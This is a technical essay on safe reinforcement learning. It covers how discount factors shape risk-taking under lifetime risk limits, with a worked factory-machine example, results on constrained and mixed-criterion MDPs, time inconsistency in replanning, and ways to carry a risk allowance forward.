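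Raising the discount factor can solve this. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that if an agent can reach a region free of violations in finitely many steps, the best policy will do so when the factor is close enough to 1. The proof compares the highest possible cost of reaching the region with the lowest possible cost of staying outside it. In the example, any factor above 0.923 is enough. But if staying outside incurs a cost of 1 only once every 100 steps, the factor has to exceed 0.9992, so even an agent with a long horizon can easily neglect rare harm.

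Discounting the benefit of safety encourages an agent to reach safety sooner, while discounting what it must give up for safety has the opposite effect. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a deterministic system earns β^N for reaching a safe set after N steps without failing on the way. Because β is below 1, the shortest safe route has the highest value. If β were 1, all successful routes would have the same value regardless of length.

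### Lost income, penalties and strict priority

Even without a limit, an agent has some reason to avoid a catastrophe that ends its rewards. Discounting caps the possible loss at the discounted value of the agent's future rewards, which is at most r_max/(1 − γ_r). For the machine at γ_r = 0.99, safe work from the next step onwards is worth 99. Without a limit, the controller would therefore refuse fast work only if the hazard of that work were above about 1%.

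The cap rises quickly as the discount factor approaches 1. With a hazard of 0.001 and γ_r above about 0.999, the lost reward alone makes the controller work safely, and the limit no longer matters. At γ_r = 0.99, the lost reward only reduces g from 1 to 0.901. It doesn't change the rate at which the price of risk rises, since the extra reward and the lost reward are discounted equally. *Recovery RL* (2020) gives the agent both reasons to be safe. A violation ends the run with no further reward, and a separate estimate of risk has its own discount factor, which can be 1.

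An agent can also benefit from ending the reward stream early. In tasks where every step gives a negative reward, failing quickly may yield a higher return than taking a long path to the goal. *ROSARL* (2023) gives an example in which the agent would enter an unsafe state to avoid the negative rewards of waiting elsewhere, unless the penalty for that state is large enough.

If a designer includes a fixed penalty for a wreck in the reward, the penalty has the same discount as the income. The controller then compares g with the hazard times the penalty, and the result is the same at every step. It always works fast if the penalty is below 901 and never does if the penalty is above that. So no fixed penalty makes the controller prefer ten fast steps followed by safe work.

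An undiscounted penalty produces a switching date, but the right penalty is hard to guess. A penalty of 820 gives ten fast steps and a 1% lifetime risk, while a penalty of 500 gives 59 fast steps and a 5.7% risk. An algorithm that adjusts the penalty λ until the risk meets the limit removes the need to guess, provided it measures the risk correctly.

The difficulty grows when harm follows long after the action that caused it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) considers unsafe actions that lead to an inevitable violation within at most H steps, after which the agent receives −C at every step. Its optimal policy avoids those actions if

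C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

Suppose the unsafe choice earns the highest possible reward for H steps and −C per step ever after, while the safe choice earns the lowest possible reward forever. C must be large enough to make the safe choice better even in this case. With rewards between 1 and 2 and a discount factor of 0.99, C must exceed 0.73 for a delay of 100 steps, 150 for 500 steps, and about 23,000 for 1,000 steps.

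*Safe Value Functions* (2021) finds the same exponential growth for a penalty on failure. Above a threshold, every policy that maximises the penalised reward is safe and also solves the problem with a hard constraint. But the threshold contains the factor 1/γ^T, where T is the longest possible time to failure, so an agent that discounts heavily may need an extremely large penalty. An undiscounted penalty avoids this problem because delay doesn't shrink it.

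Under strict priority for safety, the controller has no risk allowance to spread over time, so γ_r does not affect when it takes risks. *ROSARL* achieves the same priority through reward alone, by seeking the smallest penalty that makes an agent minimise its chance of ending in an unsafe state. In the machine example, any undiscounted penalty above 901 would be large enough.

Strict priority can fail when every plan has the same lifetime risk. If safe work had a constant hazard of 0.001 and fast work 0.002, and the machine could never stop, both would have a 100% lifetime risk of wrecking it. The controller would then choose fast work for its higher reward. To prevent this, the designer could have the controller compare risk over a finite period, or the expected time until a wreck.

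### Whether early risk is a mistake

Taking the ten fast steps immediately is the correct solution to the problem as stated, because reward is worth more early, while a wreck at step 5 uses as much of the allowance as one at step 5,000. Feinberg and Shwartz describe using two discount factors, one near 1, to model a short-term goal alongside a long-term one. An agent with such goals should take its short-term gains early when waiting doesn't help the long-term goal.

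The plan may still be wrong for the designer, depending on where γ_r came from. It serves the owner well if γ_r reflects a real interest rate, but may have no such benefit if γ_r is only a computational convenience. For an owner who cares about long-run average reward, the ten fast steps would add a 1% chance of catastrophe and no benefit, lowering the score from 1 to 0.99. The best plan for that owner would be never to work fast.

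Health economists have a similar dispute about unequal rates. In *Differential discounting in the economic evaluation of healthcare programs*, John, Koerber and Schad (2019) argue that the standard objections, including the Keeler–Cretin paradox, assume that the monetary value of health stays constant. If that value grows, planners may discount health more slowly than money, by a margin equal to the growth rate, or they can raise the value of future health gains and use one rate for everything. The paper estimates that this value grows by 0.3% to 1.5% a year in Germany. Dutch guidelines use a wider gap, discounting costs at 4% and health at 1.5% (Bedi, Yoden and Pandya, 2026, *Contributions of decision science to ethical priority-setting in climate and health research*). Those rates imply that health doubles in value relative to money about every 28 years.

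The weight the machine gives to risk, relative to reward, rises by about 1% per step. If a step is a year, that is within the German range. If a step is a minute, the weight doubles in little more than an hour, which is faster than anyone's view of safety changes. A designer can still defend the limit, because it fixes the amount of risk and lets the weight follow from the discount on reward. A designer who wants to fix the weight instead should use a penalty.

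A better objection to early risk is that an early wreck loses more years of a working machine, or of human life if people are at stake, while the limit concerns only whether a wreck happens. Delaying a 1% risk of a wreck from the start to step 500 adds about five steps of working life on average. Discounted reward gives little weight to later steps, so a designer who values them fully has to include that in the objective, for example by adding an undiscounted measure of time before failure.

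The calculation also assumes that the controller's estimate of the hazard is correct. If the true hazard is 0.01 instead of 0.001, the ten fast steps carry a risk of 9.6%, and the controller uses up its risk allowance before it can detect the error. Waiting for better information could be worth more than the reward it delays, but the controller can account for this only if its model includes uncertainty about the hazard.

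Deferring risk is harder to justify when the designer wants to limit the chance of ever failing. The plan with 220 safe steps would make sense if the danger faded over time. For example, everyone living near the machine might have a 1% chance of moving away for good at each step, and a wreck after they had left would harm nobody.

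## What the best plan looks like when discount factors differ

In the best plans for the factory machine, the controller either works fast for ten steps and safely from then on, or works safely for 220 steps and fast from then on. In both cases, its choices depend on the time step for a limited period and never change afterwards. Operations researchers proved in the 1990s that best plans take this form in a large class of problems with several discount factors.

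### From road maintenance to a theory

*A Statewide Pavement Management System* (Golabi, Kulkarni and Way, 1982) describes a model that Arizona used to choose maintenance for each mile of its 7,400-mile highway network. The model saved $14 million in its first year, almost a third of the state's preservation budget. The model's objective combined a discounted total with a long-run average. Feinberg and Shwartz call such a combination a mixed criterion, and list this paper as one of the first two on the subject.

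*Organizational Implementation and Application of Alaska's Pavement Management System*, by Johnson, Connor and Kulkarni, describes a similar system that Kulkarni also worked on. The system produces two policies. The long-term policy keeps the network in a steady condition at a constant expected budget, and the short-term policy brings the roads from their present condition to that steady state over a set number of years. Managers chose the number themselves, and they took ten years because a six-year transition would have cost about 20% more. In the later theory, the calculation determines when the policy changes.

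### Why the plan settles down

Feinberg and Shwartz (1994), in *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria*, study an agent that maximises a sum of discounted rewards, each with its own factor:

E[Σ γ_1^t r_1,t] + E[Σ γ_2^t r_2,t] + …, with 1 > γ_1 > γ_2 > …

*Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* studies an agent that maximises a sum of discounted rewards, each with its own discount factor. A cost can enter the sum as a negative reward, so the sum can include a penalty on discounted risk. The paper proves that in some problems every stationary policy, even a randomised one, falls short of the best value by more than some fixed amount. But if the states and actions are finite in number, some optimal policy depends only on the state and the date, and is stationary from some date onwards.

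Pitis's example illustrates both results. Work gives a reward of 0.3 a day with a discount factor of 0.9, and play gives 0.5 a day with a discount factor of 0.5. Playing today and working every day from tomorrow is worth 3.20. A stationary policy has to work with the same probability every day, so it is worth at most 3.00.

The proof that the plan settles down, which Carmon reviews, compares what a wrong action costs with the most it could gain:

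1. Consider only the reward with the largest factor, γ_1, and solve that problem alone. In each state, some actions are optimal and the rest are mistakes. With finitely many states and actions there is a smallest mistake, which loses some amount m above zero.
2. At date n, a mistake loses at least γ_1^n m. If there are two rewards, the most it can gain on the second is γ_2^n R, where R is the largest gap between the best and worst discounted totals of that reward from any one state.
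3. The mistake can't pay once (γ_2/γ_1)^n R is less than m. Since γ_2 is smaller than γ_1, this holds from some date N onwards.

In the example, working is optimal under the larger factor, and a day of play loses 0.3, so m is 0.3. The total value of play lies between 0 and 1, so R is 1. The ratio of the factors is 5/9, and its nth power first falls below 0.3 at n = 3. The agent must therefore work from day 3 onwards. This bound is later than necessary, because work is already better on day 1, when play would earn 0.25 and lose 0.27.

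In the long run, the best plan ranks the rewards in strict priority by discount factor, largest first. The agent chooses actions by the reward with the largest factor, breaks ties using the reward with the next largest, and so on. If a designer penalises harm and γ_c is larger than γ_r, the agent ends up choosing the safest actions and using reward only to break ties. If γ_r is larger, the priorities are reversed. The size of the penalty affects when the agent starts following this final policy, but doesn't change the policy itself.

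The wait can be long. The bound on N is roughly ln(R/m)/ln(γ_1/γ_2), so each tenfold fall in m adds about four steps when the factors are 0.9 and 0.5, but about 254 steps when they are 0.999 and 0.99. Carmon notes that lowering γ_1 very slightly can break a tie, which removes the need to compare the tied actions by the next factor but leaves a tiny m. N then grows without limit as the change in γ_1 shrinks. With infinitely many states or actions, m can be zero, and the argument then gives no bound on N.

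### Adding the date to the state

Ordinary dynamic programming, which finds a best policy by working backwards from later values to earlier ones, assumes a single discount factor. To use it here, the designer adds the date n to the state and divides all the weights at that date by γ_1^n. The reward at date n becomes

r_1 + (γ_2/γ_1)^n r_2 + …

and the whole sum has the single discount factor γ_1. In the example, work is worth 0.3 every day, while play is worth 0.5 on day 0, 0.28 on day 1 and 0.15 on day 2, all discounted at 0.9. This is an ordinary MDP, so it has an optimal policy that is stationary in the enlarged state. In the original problem, that policy depends on the state and the date.

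The enlarged problem has infinitely many states because there are infinitely many dates, but the settling date N makes the calculation finite. The algorithm finds N and the final policy, computes that policy's value from date N, and then moves backwards one date at a time, choosing the best action in each state. In the example, it starts with work from day 3 onwards, then chooses work for days 2 and 1 and play for day 0.

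The settling result also depends on discounting being exponential. *Eventually-stationary policies for Markov decision models with non-constant discounting* (Carmon and Shwartz, 2008) extends it to discount functions that are sums of infinitely many exponentials, under a condition on how the sum converges. Hyperbolic discounting, a common model of human impatience, is not in that class.

They also give a case in which no best plan ever settles into one fixed choice in each state. The weight at step n is 0.45^n, doubled on every sixth step. From a base state, the agent can take a two-step loop that pays 3 or a four-step loop that pays 4, with each payment made at the start of the loop. Carmon calculates that always taking the short loop is worth about 6.79 and always taking the long loop about 8.17. Alternating between them forever, so that the long loop always starts on a doubled step, is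 worth about 8.19.

### What a hard limit adds

A hard limit can make randomisation necessary. In *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards*, Feinberg and Shwartz (1995) allow the objective and each constraint to contain several discount factors. They prove that if some policy meets the constraints, there is an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic from some date onwards. Before that date the policy may randomise, but the total number of extra actions it uses, beyond one per state at each date, is at most the number of constraints.

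With one limit, the agent therefore needs to randomise in at most one state at one date. This result was new even for a single discount factor. Researchers already knew that a randomised stationary policy could be optimal in that case, but such a policy may have to randomise infinitely many times.

The machine's controller uses the coin toss to decide whether to take an eleventh fast step. Ten fast steps carry a lifetime risk of 0.996% and eleven carry 1.095%, so taking the eleventh with a probability of 4.5% uses exactly the 1% allowance. The reward and risk of any mixture of two plans are averages of theirs, weighted by the probability of each plan, and these two plans differ only in what the controller does at the eleventh step.

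*Constrained dynamic programming with two discount factors* (1999) gives an algorithm for minimising one discounted cost under a limit on another. The results above are enough to build such a method. The backward calculation finds the best plan for any fixed λ, and the designer raises or lowers λ based on that plan's risk. The search either finds a plan that fits the limit or narrows to a λ at which a plan inside the limit ties with one outside it. A weighted coin toss between those two plans then brings the risk exactly to the limit. For the machine, the plans with ten and eleven fast steps tie at a λ of about 815.

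These theorems require every discount factor to be below 1. An undiscounted limit on catastrophe has a discount factor of exactly 1, so the theorems don't cover it, although the machine's best plan still has the form they describe.

### When there is no best plan

Arizona's kind of mixture, a discounted total plus a long-run average, is harder to handle. Krass, Filar and Sinha (1992), in *A Weighted Markov Decision Process*, show that it may have no optimal policy. Liu and Filar (1995), in *Weighted Markov Decision Processes with Perturbation*, write the mixture as

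w(1 − γ) E[Σ γ^t r_t] + (1 − w)(long-run average reward)

where w is a weight between 0 and 1, and the factor (1 − γ) puts both parts on the scale of reward per step.

Suppose an old machine earns 1 per step. Replacing it costs 18 in that step, and the new machine earns 2 in every later step. With γ = 0.9, the discounted value is −18 + 18 = 0 if the owner replaces the machine now (step 0) and 10 if the owner keeps it forever. The long-run average per step is 2 if the owner ever replaces the machine and 1 otherwise. If the discounted value is multiplied by 1 − γ to put it on the same per-step scale, and the two measures get equal weight, replacing the machine at step n scores 1.5 − 0.5 × 0.9^n.

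| Replacement at step | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 1.326 |
| 38 | 1.491 |
| 100 | 1.99999 − 0.5 = 1.49999 |
| Never | 1.000 |

Each extra step of delay raises the score because it postpones the loss without changing the average. But delaying forever gives up the whole improvement in the average. So no plan reaches a score of 1.5, though plans can get arbitrarily close to it.

If the owner replaces the machine with probability 0.001 at each step, the score is 1.495, compared with 1 for both stationary policies that don't randomise. Waiting a fixed 50 steps before replacing it scores slightly higher, at 1.497. Krass and his co-authors identify this ordering as a general feature of the mixture, in which stationary policies that randomise can beat those that don't, and date-dependent policies can beat both.

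The agent can still come as close to optimal as it likes by pursuing discounted reward at first, then switching at a fixed date to the policy with the best long-run average. Liu and Filar's algorithm picks a date after which the remaining discounted reward is too small to matter, fixes the average-optimal policy from then on, and works backwards to the start. To come within 0.01 of 1.5, the owner should keep the old machine for 38 steps. Making the tolerance ten times smaller adds about 22 steps.

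Liu and Filar state that the upper limit is, in general, the weighted sum of the best discounted value and the best average, each found separately, so an agent can come arbitrarily close to achieving both. In the example, the limit is half of 1 plus half of 2, or 1.5. The result assumes that the best achievable average is the same from every state, which generally fails if an early mistake is permanent. A working factory machine can average 1 per step but a wrecked one averages 0, so an agent that pursues discounted reward first may wreck the machine before it switches to pursuing the long-run average.

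The designer can remove the difficulty by replacing the average with a second discounted sum whose factor is close to 1, as Feinberg and Shwartz suggest. With a second factor of 0.999, scaled in the same way, the best time to replace the old machine is step 45. With 0.9999 it is step 66, and it grows without limit as the factor approaches 1. Raising the original factor also removes the difficulty. Above 0.95, immediate replacement has the higher discounted value too, so the two parts of the objective agree. Liu and Filar show that such a threshold always exists when there are finitely many states and actions.

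In a finite model with an undiscounted limit ε on the chance of catastrophe, a best plan exists whenever any plan meets the limit. The chance of a catastrophe within n steps never falls as n grows, and the lifetime risk is the value it approaches. Suppose a series of plans with longer and longer delays all keep the lifetime risk within ε. The plan they approach then has a risk of at most ε over any finite period, and therefore over its whole lifetime. An undiscounted requirement to do something eventually, such as shutting down a profitable machine with a probability of at least 95%, can leave the agent with no best plan. The agent could meet that requirement after any finite delay, but not by delaying for ever.

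### Discounted performance with a lifetime limit

To solve the central problem, Cordiano and colleagues add three variables to the state:

- ξ_t is 1 until the first violation and 0 from then on.
- ψ_t is 1 at the step of the first violation and 0 at all others.
- φ_t = γ^t is the weight on performance at step t.

If a vehicle with γ = 0.95 first hits an obstacle at step 3, ξ takes the values 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, and ψ takes the values 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. Meanwhile φ falls from 1 to 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.81. The expected sum of ψ is the exact probability of ever hitting an obstacle, so at a fixed price λ the controller minimises

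E[Σ (φ_t ℓ_t + λψ_t)]

with no further discounting, where ℓ_t is the running cost at step t. This is the same construction as adding the date to the state and dividing by the largest discount factor, except that the largest factor is now 1. The variable φ does the work of the date.

With a discount factor of 1, repeated updates no longer automatically shrink the errors, so Cordiano and his co-authors rely on the costs being non-negative. Their estimates start at zero, never decrease from one update to the next, and approach the true value from below.

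They then prove strong duality, which means that the best value under the limit equals the best value of the penalised problem at the right λ. The proof uses a coin toss at the start to choose between a plan that meets a tighter limit and one that meets a looser limit. The expected cost and risk of this mixture lie proportionally between those of the two plans. The lowest achievable cost is therefore a convex function of the limit, so it has no jumps in the interior of its range, which is enough for duality. The proof requires some plan with a risk strictly below the limit, so it doesn't cover a limit of zero.

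To find λ, they use dual ascent. Starting from λ = 0, the algorithm computes the best policy at the current price, measures that policy's lifetime risk, and updates

λ ← max(0, λ + α(risk − ε))

The step size α shrinks over time, but slowly enough that the sum of its values is infinite. If no policy can meet the limit from the starting state, λ grows without bound.

Cordiano et al. conclude that the algorithm converges to a deterministic policy that is optimal and within the limit. Their proof assumes that the risks of the successive policies converge, but for the factory machine they don't. When λ is just above 815, the best policy takes ten fast steps, with a risk of 0.996%, and λ drifts down. When λ is just below 815, the best policy takes eleven, with a risk of 1.095%, and λ rises again. λ converges, but the policy keeps switching between these two, and the best plan has to randomise.

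Without the coin toss, the machine loses only about 0.04 of reward. The loss can be larger if a single valuable action has a 2% risk and the limit is 1%, because a policy that could take the action half the time by randomising must otherwise give it up. Continuous disturbances often make exact ties rare once the system is moving, but a tie can still occur at a fixed starting point, for instance between two routes round an obstacle.

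For systems with continuous states, two neural networks estimate the remaining cost, one before the first violation and one after it. The first network takes λ as an input, so the designer can find the right value of λ for any starting position without retraining. The controller then keeps that value for the whole run.

The method requires a model of the system and its disturbances. The theory also assumes continuous dynamics, a bounded running cost, compact sets of safe states and controls, and zero probability of landing exactly on the edge of the safe region. From these assumptions, Cordiano and his co-authors conclude that the value function is continuous, which would justify approximating it with a neural network. But lifetime risk can jump even when everything else is smooth. If a machine has a fixed chance x of failing at each step, and its controller can't change x, its chance of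 eventual failure is 0 at x = 0 and 1 for every x above 0. Over any fixed number of steps the risk varies smoothly with x, so the jump appears only over an infinite lifetime. The proof doesn't account for this jump because it assumes that the risk remaining after h steps vanishes at the same rate from all states and under all policies.

In their simulation, a vehicle moves 0.8 units per step in a direction it chooses, with random disturbances of up to 0.3 along each axis. It must reach a target on the far side of a long obstacle, with at most a 10% chance of hitting the obstacle. In 200 trials of 30 steps from one starting point, the vehicle hit the obstacle 4.5% of the time with the learned controller, at an average discounted cost of 528. With a standard predictive controller, which plans six steps ahead against 25 sampled disturbances, it hit the obstacle in 17% of trials, at a cost of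 672. The standard controller took an average of 2.94 seconds to choose each action, compared with 0.01 seconds for the learned controller.

The comparison is not demanding, since 25 samples were too few to meet the limit, as Cordiano and his co-authors acknowledge. The learned controller also achieves part of its cost saving by ignoring the obstacle after a collision.

A wider test ran 500 trials from each of 185 starting points. The collision rate was at most 10% for 168 of them, between 10% and 20% for 11, and between 20% and 71% for the other six. Cordiano and his co-authors suggest approximation errors and limited training data as causes; they had trained the networks on only 200 sampled positions. A cautious controller could stay clear of the obstacle from every one of these starting points, because the vehicle's speed exceeds the largest disturbance along either axis.

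## Why an agent that replans can overspend its risk allowance

The best plan for the factory machine under a 1% lifetime limit is ten fast steps followed by safe work forever. Suppose the controller takes the ten fast steps, the machine is still running, and the controller makes a new plan with a fresh 1% allowance. The machine is in the same state as at the start, so the new plan is the same as the old one. If the controller replans every ten steps, it never reaches the safe part of any plan. It works fast forever and is certain to wreck the machine eventually, even though each plan, if followed to the end, has a lifetime risk just under 1%.

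The chance of a wreck reaches about 9.5% after ten plans and passes one half with the seventieth. Replanning less often slows the rise in risk, but even if the controller replans only every 1,000 steps and works fast for ten of them, the lifetime risk is still 100%. The discounted reward doesn't reveal the problem, because working fast forever has a value of 182, compared with 108.6 for the original plan. By that measure, the controller is doing better than planned.

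The controller exceeds its risk allowance because discounting leads it to put the risk at the start of each plan, and it carries out only the start before replanning. When risk is discounted more heavily than reward, replanning makes the controller take less risk than it planned. In the earlier example with γ_c = 0.99 and γ_r = 0.995, the best plan was 220 safe steps followed by fast work forever. A controller that renews its discounted limit every ten steps always has 220 safe steps ahead of it, so it never works fast. It earns 200 instead of the planned 244 and never wrecks the machine.

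### Three responses to a change of plan

Both controllers are time-inconsistent because they abandon their plans without having learned anything new. The economist Robert Strotz analysed this problem for people who plan their spending in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956). He showed that, without further assumptions, a plan stays optimal at every later date only if the discount function is exponential. He also described what people can do if they foresee that they will change their minds.

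A person who foresees that they will change their plan can bind their later choices, while one who doesn't follows each day's new plan, as the machine's controller does. An engineer could bind the controller with a lock that disables fast work after ten fast steps. This secures the full 108.6 and needs only a counter, but a lock on actions can't adjust for facts that the plan left out. If the true hazard turns out to be 0.01, the controller should stop long before the tenth step, and a rigid commitment to the first plan would prevent that. It is safer to fix the risk allowance and let the controller choose how to use it.

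If an agent cannot bind itself to a plan, Strotz recommends "the best plan among those that he will actually follow". Economists now call an agent sophisticated if it plans around its own later choices and naive if it ignores them. Robert Pollak proved in 1968 that both kinds save the same amount if their utility is logarithmic.

Suppose the machine will run for 1,000 steps, and at each step the controller applies a fresh 1% limit to the risk from that step onward, including the risk from its own later choices. We can work out what it does by starting from the end. On the last step it works fast, since the risk is only 0.1%, and it does the same on the nine steps before it. At the step before those, an eleventh fast step would raise the risk to 1.095%, so the controller must work safely. The same is true at every earlier step. The machine therefore works safely for 990 steps and then fast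 for ten. It stays within the limit, but the fast steps come so late that they add less than 0.001 of discounted reward, compared with 8.6 if they came at the start.

If the machine never retires, no consistent plan exists, at least among plans that depend only on the state and the date. If a plan's lifetime risk is below 100%, the remaining risk must shrink towards zero as time passes. Eventually the limit leaves room for another fast step, and from then on the controller works fast at every step. That makes a wreck certain, which contradicts the assumption that the risk is below 100%. If a wreck is certain from the beginning, the plan breaks the limit. Mathematicians have found consistent plans of this kind for other problems, such as deciding when an insurer should pay dividends.

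### Weights that remember the past

In Pitis's example of work and play, replanning also loses reward. The best plan delays work by one day and is worth 3.20, slightly more than the 3.18 for a two-day delay, but an agent that replans every day ends up with 1.00. A day's play earns 0.5, a day's work earns 0.3, and today's choice doesn't affect what the agent can do tomorrow. Foresight therefore doesn't help, because the agent prefers to play today whatever it expects to do later. It would need some form of commitment even to follow the stationary plan of always working, which is worth 3.00.

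According to Pitis's theorem, the problem comes from combining objectives with a rule that stays the same over time. The theorem adds two technical conditions to the axioms in the background section: the rule must work for any set of individual preferences, and no objective can be irrelevant.

The proof compares two ways of calculating the same difference:

1. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the combined value must be a weighted sum of the separate values. Call the weights w_work and w_play.
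2. Take two courses of action from tomorrow onwards that are equally good for work but differ by D in their value for play.
3. Seen from today, play has a discount factor of 0.5, so the combined values differ by w_play × 0.5 × D.
4. Seen from tomorrow, they differ by w_play × D. If today's preferences agree with tomorrow's, the combined objective must have a discount factor γ of its own, and today's difference is γ × w_play × D.
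5. The two results are equal only if γ = 0.5. The same argument with the objectives swapped gives γ = 0.9.

No single γ can equal both discount factors. Instead, the weights can depend on the past, with each one multiplied by its own discount factor after every step. Play then counts for less than work from the second day, so the agent starts work as planned. This requires storing one number per objective rather than the whole past. Cordiano and colleagues' variable φ_t serves the same purpose for a discounted running cost.

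The machine's controller still needs memory if a penalty replaces the limit, because it can fail in the same way. With an undiscounted penalty of 820, fast work is worthwhile for the first ten steps. By step 10, discounting has cut the weight of reward by about a tenth, so the penalty is 907 in current terms. Fast work is worthwhile only while that figure is below 901, so the controller switches to safe work. If it instead resets the penalty to 820 with each new plan, it works fast forever.

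Pitis doesn't think consistency settles the matter. If today's preferences fix all later choices, the agent at the first moment is in effect a dictator whose wishes later generations have to carry out. Giving each generation's preferences some positive weight doesn't help much, because with infinitely many generations and bounded utilities, a finite number of early ones still decide the outcome. Ignoring the date and maximising average value leads to working every day, which is worth 3.00, although playing once would benefit the first generation and harm nobody.

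Pitis proposes two compromises. Under N-step commitment, the agent follows one plan for N steps and then resets its weights. In the example, playing once and then working for 30 days is worth more than 3.00, whatever happens afterwards. Under historical discounting, the agent blends the inherited weights with fresh ones at every step, using a number η between 0 (no memory) and 1 (full consistency). Pitis tests this on an agent whose tastes shift over ten steps towards playing once every ten steps. With η = 0.98, the agent plays once, works for 50 steps and then adopts the new pattern. By the first planner's standards, this behaviour is worth 3.198, almost the full 3.200. The agent's behaviour with η = 0 is worth 2.635 by the same standards.

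N-step commitment and historical discounting are attractive compromises for changing tastes, but they are dangerous for a lifetime risk limit. N-step commitment renews the machine's allowance every N steps, which makes a wreck certain however large N is. Historical discounting is less drastic, but with η = 0.98 and γ_r = 0.99, the weight on reward levels off at about 67% of its initial value instead of fading to zero. A recurring risk with a large enough reward is then worth taking every time. Pitis's argument about dictatorship concerns whose preferences should count, and later planners may have good reason to change the limit, but neither point implies that each planner should get a new allowance for the same catastrophe. If two planners each use a 1% allowance, they expose the same people to a total risk of about 2%.

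### Whether a survived risk should still count

After ten fast steps without a wreck, the controller's past risks have come to nothing. One could ask why they should restrict it now. Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, raised an objection of this kind to limits on expected costs. His example, with the numbers that Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011) give in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, begins with a coin toss:

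- On heads, the process earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states, whatever the controller does.
- On tails, the controller chooses between action a, which earns $10 per step, and action b, which earns $20 per step but spends 10% of the time in bad states.

The expected share of time in bad states may not exceed 12.5%. If the controller plans to take b, the expected share is 15%, the average of 20% for one outcome of the coin toss and 10% for the other, so it has to plan on a. But a controller that started at the choice, with the same limit and no coin toss, would take b, because 10% is within the limit. The best policy from the start is therefore not the best policy from a state it leads to, which conflicts with Bellman's principle of optimality, the basis of dynamic programming.

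The same objection applies to the machine, because it can end up in separate parts of the problem that never reconnect. Once wrecked, it can't return to running. *On Bellman's principle of optimality and Reinforcement learning* (2023) points out that the same is true of any task of reaching a target while avoiding danger. It makes the calculation workable again by treating the problem as a game in which one player chooses the actions and the other sets the penalty for breaking the limit.

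Chong and colleagues show that a form of Bellman's principle holds if the limit changes as the process runs. In Haviv's example, heads uses up 10 of the 12.5 percentage points, which leaves 2.5 for tails. Since tails comes up half the time, the limit at the choice after tails is 5%, which b exceeds. The penalty for time in bad states, however, is the same at every state the process can reach. A controller can therefore carry either the penalty or the revised limit from one state to the next, but not the original limit.

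They doubt that this would satisfy Haviv, because the choice after tails still depends on what would have happened after heads. They also give an example in which the revised limit is far too loose. Someone buys a lottery ticket and wants to keep the expected share of time spent broke below 30%. Under the best plan, people who lose are broke 20% of the time, which leaves some of the limit unused. All of the unused part goes to winners, who are rare. If the chance of winning is 1 in 100, the limit for winners is over 1,000% of the time, so it rules out nothing, and the best plan is for a winner to squander the money.

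Haviv's remedy is to apply the limit to each run separately instead of to the average over runs. No policy can then comply in his own example, because every run that begins with heads exceeds 12.5%. For a catastrophe, the remedy amounts to a ban on risk, because a run either contains a catastrophe or doesn't, and any run that contains one breaks a 1% limit.

Chong and colleagues would instead limit only the outcomes that the controller can still affect. In Haviv's example, this means ignoring heads after tails has come up, which allows b. But the same rule would be disastrous for the machine, because the controller can no longer affect the wrecks it risked at earlier steps. If it leaves them out, it gives itself a new 1% risk allowance at every step.

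The objection is reasonable when the past risk came from outside the agent, as with the coin. It is much weaker when the agent chose the risk, because ignoring past risks would let it take the same risk again indefinitely. A designer who believes that past risks never matter should give risk a constant weight relative to reward. The machine would then either always work fast or never do so, as the earlier comparison of penalties showed.

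### Carrying the allowance forward

The simplest repair for the machine is to update the allowance. Let α be the largest permitted probability of a wreck from now on, and h the hazard of the next step. Either the machine is wrecked now, or it survives and faces the risk that remains:

α = h + (1 − h)α′

so the allowance after a survived step is

α′ = (α − h)/(1 − h)

One fast step reduces a 1% allowance to 0.9009%. After ten fast steps, 0.0045% is left, so the controller can take an eleventh with a probability of about 4.5%, as in the original plan. The controller can now replan any number of times without exceeding the limit, because each new plan has to fit within what the earlier ones left over. Simple subtraction, α − h, is slightly stricter, so it also stays within the limit.

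A cruder method gives the plans shrinking allowances of 0.5%, 0.25%, 0.125% and so on. These add up to 1%, so the lifetime risk can't exceed 1% however many plans there are. With ten steps per plan, the machine works fast for five steps in the first plan, two in the second and one in the third. The controller doesn't carry unused allowance over to later plans.

| Allowance | Memory between plans | Discounted reward | Lifetime risk |
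|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh 1% for every plan | None | 182 | 100% |
| Shrinking shares | Number of plans so far | 106.8 | 0.8% |
| Carried forward | Remaining allowance | 108.6 | 1% |
| None (always safe) | None | 100 | 0 |

The best stationary policy within the risk limit is to always work safely, because any constant chance of working fast makes an eventual wreck certain. A policy that remembers a single number can earn 8.6 more reward than that.

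The calculation is harder when the next state is random, because the controller has to divide its allowance among the possible states. Suppose 0.9% remains and there is a one-in-ten chance of a very profitable rush order. The controller could set the allowance to 9% if the order comes and zero otherwise, since the average is still 0.9%. The planning algorithm must then treat the allowance as part of the state. Tracking it in steps of 0.01% from 0 to 1% multiplies the number of states by 101.

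*Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints* (2021) studies this situation for model predictive control, where the controller replans at every step and carries out only the first action of each plan. The constraint is a minimum probability of staying safe for the whole mission. Engineers want such a controller to be recursively feasible, meaning that if it can satisfy its constraints now, it can also satisfy them at the next step. The paper proves this in expectation, so the probability of safety may fall below the minimum after some outcomes, as long as it is high enough after others to make up for it.

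A stronger guarantee is available if the controller always has a safe fallback. In *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2025), the controller can always form a valid new plan by taking the unused part of the old one and adding one more action that keeps the system in a safe final region. The paper proves that the actions the controller carries out keep the system safe with a chosen high probability. Feasibility alone would not guarantee this. The machine's controller always has a feasible plan, but it overspends because each new plan gets a fresh 1% allowance.

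Sometimes bad luck or a wrong model leaves no plan within the remaining risk allowance. If the machine has 0.5% left and develops a fault, even the safest course may carry a risk of 2%. *Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires* (2025) deals with disturbances that have no maximum size, where no controller can rule out such cases. Its controller relaxes the constraints by the smallest amount that makes a plan possible. For the machine, this would mean raising the limit to 2%. Resetting the allowance to 1% would still leave no feasible plan, and if the controller dropped the limit, the machine would go back to working fast.

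### Budgets for harm that has already happened

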